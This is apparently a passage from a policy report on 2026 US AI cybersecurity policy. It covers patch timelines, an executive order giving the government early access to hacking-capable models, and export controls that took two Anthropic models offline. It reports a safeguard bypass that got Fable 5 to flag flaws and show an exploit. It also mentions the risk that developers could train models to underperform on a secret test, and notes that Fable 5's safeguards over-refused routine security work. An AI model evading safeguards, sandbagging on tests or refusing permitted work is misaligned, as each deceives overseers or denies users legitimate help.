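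*CIP-007-6 R2 Security Patch Management* (Rosemond, 2026) describes the federal timetable for electric utilities, which must review new patches at least every 35 days and then have another 35 days to install them or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. A utility could therefore follow the rule for 70 days and still be running the flawed software.

Finding more flaws makes it harder to keep up with patching. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and every customer then had to install them. Organizations were already falling behind. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for the security company Qualys, reports that organizations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but still had 35 percent of known-exploited flaws open after 28 days, up from 27 percent in 2024. Qualys sells software for this problem, but its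 analysis drew on more than a billion repair records.

Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Given the public notice of a flaw and the code that fixed it, Mythos Preview could build a working attack on Linux, in one case in half a day for under $1,000. A patched flaw may therefore put hospitals in more danger than one nobody has noticed, if most of them have not yet installed the patch.

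The argument depends on the worst security flaws being fixed by the time the model is released. It allows for safeguards that keep attackers from using everything the model can do. Anthropic planned to release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards, and in May it said that no company had them yet. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the fixes would have to be enough on their own.

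### Thirty days or ninety

The June order settled on a government testing period of up to 30 days. An earlier draft had 90, according to the Brennan Center. A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make to repairs. It uses these numbers:

- Testers report a serious flaw on the first day, and defenders can use the whole period for repairs. Both are assumptions, and both are generous.
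- The maintainer needs 14 days to write a patch. This is Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. It presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet.
- Half of ordinary organizations install the patch within 43 days, half of the rest within another 43, and so on. The 43 days are Verizon's median. The steady halving is an assumption.
- For hospitals, the halving time is 244 days. This assumes that Cobalt's figure for all kinds of serious findings also describes patches.

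If *d* is the number of days since the patch appeared and *h* is the halving time, the share of organizations protected is 1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*). A 30-day head start leaves 16 days for installation, and a 90-day one leaves 76.

| | 30-day head start | 90-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| Days left to install the patch | 16 | 76 |
| Ordinary organizations protected at release | 23% | 71% |
| Hospitals protected at release | 4% | 19% |

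The shorter head start is also more sensitive to delay. If confirming and reporting the flaw takes two weeks, a 30-day head start leaves only two days for installation, and the share of ordinary organizations protected falls from 23 percent to 3 percent. With a 90-day head start, it falls only from 71 percent to 63 percent. These figures all assume that a patch exists. If maintainers patch only 40 percent of the flaws in time, about the highest rate consistent with the open-source figures for May to November, the original shares fall from 23 percent to 9 percent with 30 days and from 71 percent to 28 percent with 90 days.

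On these numbers, a month is enough time to write patches but does little to protect hospitals, and even three months leaves four in five hospitals exposed. The danger is somewhat less than these figures suggest, because defenders can start with the most dangerous flaws and the most exposed machines. They can also take measures that don't require a patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or disconnecting old equipment from the internet. A few weeks' warning probably helps more with these measures than with patching. But officials would be promising far too much if they said a 30-day review would give rural hospitals time to repair their systems.

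### Secret intelligence, weapons and the military

One argument for involving a government, rather than leaving matters to Anthropic and its partners, is that intelligence agencies know things companies do not. An agency that watches foreign hackers may know which kinds of software they are studying. It could tell a developer that a seemingly minor skill in its model is the one an enemy lacks, and could tell defenders what to fix first.

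CISA's public list of exploited flaws provides the kind of warning described in the intelligence argument, but a third of the flaws on it were still open four weeks after CISA added them. Hospitals knew what to fix but lacked the staff to do it. Secret intelligence may help more during testing, where it can change what testers look for, but the public cannot check a decision based on it. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks while helping to protect American ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret rather than report it.

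Biological and chemical weapons call for a different argument, because a 30-day delay before release gives developers time to patch software but does not make people immune to a pathogen. If testers find that a model could guide an amateur through making one, the useful responses are to change the model, add safeguards, or keep the weights private. Early testing is still valuable, perhaps more than for hacking, since a dangerous skill may appear only when testers give the model software tools, as the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. This supports testing and fixing models, and in an extreme case stopping a release, but it gives no reason to choose a particular number of weeks for a delay.

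The military argument has two versions. The first is defensive. The armed forces depend on civilian power, communications and transport, so a flaw in a port's computers is also a military problem. Anthropic made this point in April, naming China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks that threaten military readiness. The second is that the capability must be kept from rivals. A senior White House official told reporters that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the two officials most involved in punishing Anthropic, feared misuse and wanted to stop the technology "ending up in China", according to TechCentral.ie. The defensive work ends when the flaws are repaired, but the second argument could justify holding a model back for as long as the rivalry lasts, so people worried about gatekeeping have more reason to fear it.

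### Whether CISA could use the time

CISA is the agency that would help small hospitals and utilities act on a warning. By June 2026, the Trump administration had shrunk the agency's workforce by a third and pushed out almost every senior career official, according to the Brennan Center. It had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by another $700 million.

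The cuts to CISA matter because the longest delays come after a patch exists, in places with few computer staff, where the agency's help is needed. It is true that CISA does not write patches, that Microsoft and the Linux maintainers can work without it, and that the NSA has mostly escaped the budget cuts. The June order also gives the Treasury the lead in a new clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Treasury, which knows banks well, has little knowledge of hospitals. The cuts do not refute the case for early access, but the government was dismantling much of its ability to use the time it was asking for.

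### Rivals and open weights

In June, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that holding a model back achieves little if another company releases an equivalent one. He pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and to new open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, but conceded that none of them had been shown to match Mythos.

The evidence of GPT-5.5's hacking ability is fairly strong. It completed the UK institute's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview but half as often as the newer one. Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. However, OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers, so it can watch for abuse and block it.

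The lead over open-weight models seems to have been longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the government test in July, close to Opus 4.6's result from April but well short of Mythos Preview's 22. If the April and July results are comparable, a 90-day delay that began in April would have ended before the strongest open-weight model independently tested had caught up. A year-long delay might have outlasted the lead, because models' hacking abilities were improving quickly. The UK institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a leading model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

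In the worked example, a rival's release ends the head start early. If an equally dangerous model appears on day 60 of a planned 90, ordinary organizations have had 46 days to install the patch, and 52 percent of them are protected, compared with 71 percent after the full 90 days. That is still more than twice the share that a 30-day head start would have protected.

### The cost of withholding a repair tool

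Krikorian's other objection is that the model the government fears is also the best tool for fixing the problem. His own organization, Mozilla, had scanned Firefox with Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs, then found 271 with Mythos Preview. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that a single such bug "would have been red-alert in 2025", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Every software maker without access to the model presumably had similar flaws it could not see. Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favored defenders, because there are more of them and they cooperate better. More than 80 security experts made a similar case in an open letter that month.

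Carlini and colleagues agree with him about the long run. They compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Security researchers once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but now rely on them to protect open-source code. Carlini and colleagues still think attackers could gain in the short run if developers release such models carelessly. Their disagreement with him is therefore about that period, and the patching figures support caution. An attacker needs only one open flaw, and a hospital that takes eight months to fix half of its serious flaws will have many.

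Withholding Mythos Preview also hinders attackers more than defenders, at least for a while. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and public models could already find many. Mythos Preview's most dramatic improvement was in exploiting flaws, which defenders need to do much less. Still, the difference between 22 bugs and 271 is too large to dismiss, even though the two scans covered different versions of Firefox and may not have been equally thorough.

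Restricting access hurts some groups more than others. A rural hospital loses little directly, because it does not write its own software and could do nothing with a list of flaws in someone else's. Small software companies, independent security researchers and open-source maintainers who were not invited lose more. Who controls access matters less to them than whether there is a quick and fair way to apply, and Anthropic offered its three tiers only in October, six months after the first partners were named. Mozilla achieved its success while it had the model and the public did not. That is good evidence for giving defenders early access, but weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had received the model on the same day.

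## The June 2026 executive order on early access

Executive Order 14409 invites AI companies to give the government access to models that are unusually good at hacking for up to 30 days before selected outside organizations get them. President Trump signed it in private on June 2, 2026, twelve days after calling off a public ceremony for a very similar draft. Companies may decline, but critics doubt that they realistically can, and worry about how officials could use a process whose central test is secret.

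### The signing that Trump called off

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", in one official's words. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would turn into licensing and make America lose its lead over China. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

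Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft too, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, found only one other notable change, a requirement that the lead agencies also consult the Commerce Secretary. The leaked draft, as quoted in PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), already contained the clause against mandatory licensing in the same words, so the clause was not a concession to the objectors.

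### What the order tells agencies to do

Most of the order concerns the defense of computer systems rather than AI companies. These are its main instructions, with the deadlines that the Congressional Research Service worked out:

| Section | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | Give priority to defending military and national security systems | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Strengthen civilian agencies' systems; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | July 2 |
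| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | July 2 |
| 2(e), 2(f) | Look for grant money for AI flaw detection; hire more security specialists | July 2; August 1 |
| 3(a) | Build a classified test and set the threshold for a covered frontier model | August 1 |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for early access | August 1 |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

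Under section 3, a model would go through four stages:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners together, and the partners get the model.
4. The developer releases the model more widely, at a time the order does not set.

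News reports often treated the last two stages as one. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, and Defense One (2026) both described the 30 days as coming before public release. In the White House text, they come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners". A public release could follow the next day, months later or never, because, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, nothing limits how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

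If partners had a model for 60 days after the government's 30, and officials passed on flaws as they found them, hospitals would have about three months to install patches before attackers could use the model. But everyone outside the chosen group would wait just as long for the model.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still be within the framework. The text leaves open whether the government's access ends once partners have the model. It also does not mention foreign testers, so a company could not tell from it whether the UK institute may have a model during the first 30 days. This was one of the reported worries about the draft's longer window.

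### The NSA's secret threshold

Section 3(a) requires the lead agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' hacking ability. The NSA director makes the final decision after consulting several officials, including the heads of CISA and the White House cyber office. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which skills worry the government most. But as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned its clients, secrecy also means that companies may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public never gets to comment on the standard.

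The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent" that the government could "weaponize" against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. He still called the order a step in the right direction.

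On paper, a designation carries no penalty. It only identifies the models the government would like to see early. An official who wanted to use a designation to hurt a company would also need some other power.

### Choosing the partners

Under section 3(b)(iii), developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure aim suggests partners such as power companies, hospitals and the makers of their software, but "secure innovation" could cover almost any business that wants a better model before its competitors.

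Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview on its own. The order would give the government a role in such decisions but no criteria for making them. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the order, concede that it gives officials a way "to pick winners and losers" and that organizations left out may be less prepared for new attacks. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection. A business with Washington lawyers is more likely to act on that advice than a rural water company.

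### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) assigns the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws to avoid duplicate work, to find and confirm flaws, and to decide which repairs come first. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon.

People who use AI to find software flaws can report them through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the companies or volunteers who maintain the code. The government will also search for flaws itself, using models including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). Gold Eagle cannot order anyone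 to fix a flaw, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes.

A month after the launch, security experts had little faith in the first two jobs. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought that organizations using Mythos and similar models had already become much better at sorting real flaws from false ones. He saw more value in the third, because the government can tell people about a flaw and what to do. Officials know which industries foreign hackers target, and that could help a utility decide which of a hundred patches to install first.

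A staff shortage may limit even that. Moussouris said the CERT center did not have enough analysts, so reports could sit for weeks or months. Such a delay would use up the whole 30 days. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

A database of unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to a hostile government, and companies may hesitate to contribute without legal protection. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advised them to look first to a 2015 law that shields businesses when they share threat information. It noted that the law was due to expire at the end of that month, though a long-term renewal by Congress had widespread support.

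### What small hospitals, banks and utilities get

Section 2(c)(iii) directs CISA only to "facilitate access" to security tools and services for small hospitals, banks and utilities. It does not entitle them to anything, and CISA's binding directives generally do not apply to private organizations.

The order also provides no new money, so agencies must carry it out with what Congress has already given them. Section 2(e) seeks grants only for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Those grants would not help hospitals install patches, which is harder for them than finding flaws. According to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), CISA began by offering AI tools to federal agencies, but it has been weakened by cuts and probably could not manage the rest.

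### Section 3(c) and the powers it leaves alone

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or a permit. Agencies therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but section 3(c) does not stop them from using a different law. The provision is narrower than Defense One reported when it wrote that the order "forbids" agencies to impose licensing.

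Section 5(a) preserves all of agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department's export office used such authority against Anthropic ten days after the order. The administration also gave up little by adding section 3(c), since, as Just Security argues, courts would quickly have blocked a licensing scheme that no statute authorized.

A company could not enforce the clause in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no legally enforceable rights. Presidents routinely include this language in executive orders. It does not prevent lawsuits based on the Constitution or a statute, as Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon show, but a developer could not sue merely because officials had kept a model for 40 days instead of 30.

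### Disagreements, appeals and content

The order has no procedure for disagreements. Suppose that on day 28 NSA testers find a serious problem, but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. The order neither requires the developer to wait nor protects it if it goes ahead. It also has no rule for cases where the two sides want different partners, and no way for a developer to appeal a designation. A compulsory scheme with these gaps would probably fail the *Freedman* test, which a voluntary scheme does not have to pass.

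The order also neither requires nor forbids reviewing a model's output about politics. Designation depends only on hacking ability, but no clause limits officials' questions to hacking once they have the model. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face "more probing questions" about their training data and their own safety tests, among other things. Section 3(b)(ii) does require appropriate terms on how the government uses the model, so the agencies designing the framework could have written a limit there.

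### The leverage argument

Loesel's fear that a security review could become a speech review rests on four steps:

1. A developer spends a fortune on a model and cannot earn the money back until release.
2. If release depends on officials' approval, each week of waiting costs the company a great deal and the officials very little.
3. Officials can therefore obtain concessions that no law entitles them to.
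4. The concessions can begin with security and, under later officials, extend to what the model says.

Loesel published this argument on May 7 in response to a *New York Times* report about a plan that he thought would effectively require government approval. The text of the signed order does not require approval, so the second step of his argument fails there. To apply the argument to the order, critics have to show that companies cannot refuse in practice. They can cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which lost government business after turning down a demand. Ropes & Gray describes a milder pressure. Once most developers take part, a company that stays out may look careless to customers and investors.

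The last step in the critics' argument needs more evidence than they have offered. If officials asked a company to change its model's political answers, the request would cause a scandal if it became public, and a court could strike it down for favoring a viewpoint. These checks depend largely on disclosure. The order calls for nondisclosure requirements to protect developers' secrets, but does not specify whether companies may reveal what officials asked of them.

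### Whether the largest companies benefit

Just Security instead considers why companies would join a scheme they are free to refuse. Its explanation relies on the idea of a chokepoint, a hub in an economic or information network whose controller can cut others off. If the government and a leading developer together decide who gets the best models, the developer gains official approval and its favored customers gain a head start, while smaller companies have to catch up. Section 3(b) also has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, so the leading companies help write the rules.

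The companies' reactions fit this account fairly well. The three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all welcomed the signed order, and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would go further and push for mandatory evaluations. Zuckerberg, whose company is not among the three, reportedly opposed the draft. But polite statements are easy to make, and companies may have other reasons to support testing, including a sincere belief that the models are dangerous.

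The theory also doesn't easily explain why a developer would want the partner stage to last. A few dozen partners are unlikely to pay as much as the whole market, and a rival outside the scheme could sell a similar model to everyone else. Long exclusivity would make sense mainly if the partners paid very well or the government held back rivals too. A short partner stage is more plausible, and it would still give the chosen customers an advantage.

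### The case for the order

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as voluntary cooperation and denies that the administration is "picking winners and losers". In a social media post on the day of the signing, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", and that it was not doing so.

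The best part of this defense is that the order limits the examination to hacking ability. An examiner who may judge only whether a model can break into computers has much less excuse to ask about its politics than one with a general duty to prevent harm, as in Biden's order or China's rules. The confidentiality terms help companies more than the public, because they make it safer to hand over an unreleased model but harder for outsiders to check that officials judged only hacking ability.

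Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without the order, officials worried about a model would still ask for access, but through private calls and on terms that changed from case to case. They add that after a serious attack, a frightened government might impose something far harsher. They are right that a written process is easier to criticize than a telephone call. But the order does not require officials to use the process, and it preserves the powers that make private calls effective, so companies could face both the process and the calls.

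### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A refusal would be better evidence of whether the order is voluntary than participation is, because companies may take part whether they are satisfied or afraid. If a developer declined to share a covered model, or released one over officials' objections, and kept its contracts and its freedom to export, the order's defenders would have strong evidence that it is voluntary. If an agency responded by imposing an export control or canceling a contract, critics would have evidence that the government was using these powers as leverage, especially if the agency had shown no earlier concern about the company.

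The requests themselves would be the best evidence about the fear over content. If every request concerned hacking, that would support the defenders, while a single request to change an answer about immigration or the president would support Loesel. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August and had still not released it in September, so the public cannot yet check even the rules for making requests.

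A list of trusted partners and the dates when they and the public got each model would test the claim about incumbents. The claim would be weaker if the list included small software makers and hospital groups, and stronger if the list were mostly the developers' largest customers and the public waited many months.

The order will protect people only if hospitals and utilities fix their security flaws faster than they did before it. In August, Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline while it still could, because otherwise nobody would ever know whether the order had helped.

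## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether the department had the power to impose it.

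### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations and sold Fable 5 to the public.

Anthropic considered Fable 5 fit for general sale because of its safeguards. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its own staff, US officials, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, so it monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days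 to help investigate them.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way to bypass a safeguard. The law firm Steptoe reports that the bypass got the model to flag security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how a flaw could be exploited. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

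The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account on June 13. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the government then acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

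The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a license to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

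American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, and serving one foreigner by mistake could have broken the law, so it took the models offline for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order also cut off the UK institute, which was still testing the models.

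Published accounts give different day counts. For example, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts Lutnick's second letter one week after the first, but the letters are dated two weeks apart.

| Date | Event | Days after the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models | |
| June 12 | Lutnick requires a license; Anthropic switches both models off | 0 |
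| June 26 | Lutnick lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 | 14 |
| June 30 | Lutnick ends the requirement for both models | 18 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 |

The June 26 letter listed the approved organizations in an annex and also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days the government chose by name who could use Mythos 5, which is a clear case of gatekeeping. The June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement after Anthropic agreed to conditions.

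### The four parts of the legal argument

Lutnick's letter combined four pieces of export law:

1. **The "is informed" letter.** The Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
2. **The military-intelligence provision.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows such a notice when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
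3. **Interim controls.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It had never used this provision against a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.
4. **Deemed exports.** Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

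The military-intelligence provision fits a worldwide ban poorly because it concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's letter also covered British testers and Canadian programmers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice odd and notes that Lutnick named no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

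The interim controls raise a procedural problem. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to ask Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters don't go through the process used for license applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true, but the members had asked about a separate requirement in the statute.

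The department also had no rule on AI models that it could rely on. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration would have controlled the export of some models' weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Mayer Brown believes the Anthropic letter may be the first time the department has treated a model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

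### Whether answering a prompt is an export

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. When people use Fable 5, they send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receive text back. They never see the model's weights, source code or design. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology.

The department's past statements support that view. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code behind it. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to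 extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's best answer is that access may transfer technology through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another one. A foreign laboratory can acquire some of a model's abilities this way without obtaining the weights. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this argument, because it has often accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

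The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that answering a prompt should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible. This is a good argument from the wording of the rule, but it is less convincing about the danger, since reconstructing source code is slow and difficult while AI companies distill models routinely. Still, distillation takes a great many prompts, so it would more easily justify limiting heavy users than banning every foreigner. Distillation was also not the danger officials raised in June.

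Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He considered three things the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including researchers it might need to repair the safeguard.
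- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that helps someone build such software might therefore qualify, and sending it to the user would clearly release it.
- **All access to the model.** Rozenshtein thinks it "far from clear" that this is an export. The government could defend a total ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers.

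He and the Harvard Law Review essay largely agree on the third point but differ over dangerous answers. The essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, did not mention particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Treating the text of an answer as the controlled item would also make the free-speech objection much stronger, because the government would then be requiring a license to communicate information.

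Another possible defense for Anthropic was section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts software already widely available to the public. If giving someone access to a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. If it doesn't, there was no deemed export. But the exemption does not clearly apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic let the public use the model while keeping its weights secret. It would not cover Mythos 5, which was never available to the public.

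The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been a simple substitute. They already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that the exemption covers a model's answers.

### *Legion Legaltech v. United States*

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23, Legion sued in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to cancel the restriction. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and planned to ask for an order suspending the restriction during the case.

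Legion argued that the department had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allowed. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It also argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. That argument would have let a judge protect access to a model without deciding whether a model's answers count as speech.

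No judge ruled on the dispute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored foreign access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Legion had better evidence of injury than the social-media users who lost *Murthy v. Missouri*, because it could point to a specific government letter and a product that disappeared the same day. But the government lifted the restriction a week after Legion sued, which left little time for a ruling. A government can avoid a ruling on its authority by restricting a model for a few weeks and then making a deal, even if the restriction harms everyone who depended on the model. The *Freedman* safeguards would have addressed this by requiring officials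 to go to court quickly themselves.

Anthropic showed more restraint in June than it had in March, when it sued the Pentagon within five days of receiving a formal designation. In June it negotiated with the Commerce Department every day, and when reporters asked about Legion's lawsuit, it pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A company earning nothing from its best models has a strong reason to settle, whatever it thinks of the government's legal case. Loesel described this kind of pressure in May.

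### What the security experts objected to

On June 14, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restriction. By the time SC Media covered the letter, 126 people had signed it, including security chiefs from Zoom and other companies, and a former NSA official responsible for AI.

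The signatories argued that the bypass had exposed nothing special, because GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same things, and because finding flaws in code is ordinary defensive work. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully automatic attacks.

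Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who also signed, had read the research behind the dispute. She concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA. Anthropic had chosen her to review the research, so she was not neutral, but she had seen more of the evidence than most commentators. Steptoe reports that Fable 5 showed how to abuse a flaw in one case, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than the signatories' description of it as code review.

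Some experts found the letter inconsistent. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that the signatories called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at hacking, yet complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. He added that most defenders could not use Mythos. The signatories' two claims can both be true if the bypass exposed only a small and common part of what the models could do. But Fable 5's safeguards refused so much security work that the signatories called them a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day" (Nusca, 2026, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*). So the serious loss for finding flaws was probably Mythos 5, which had few users.

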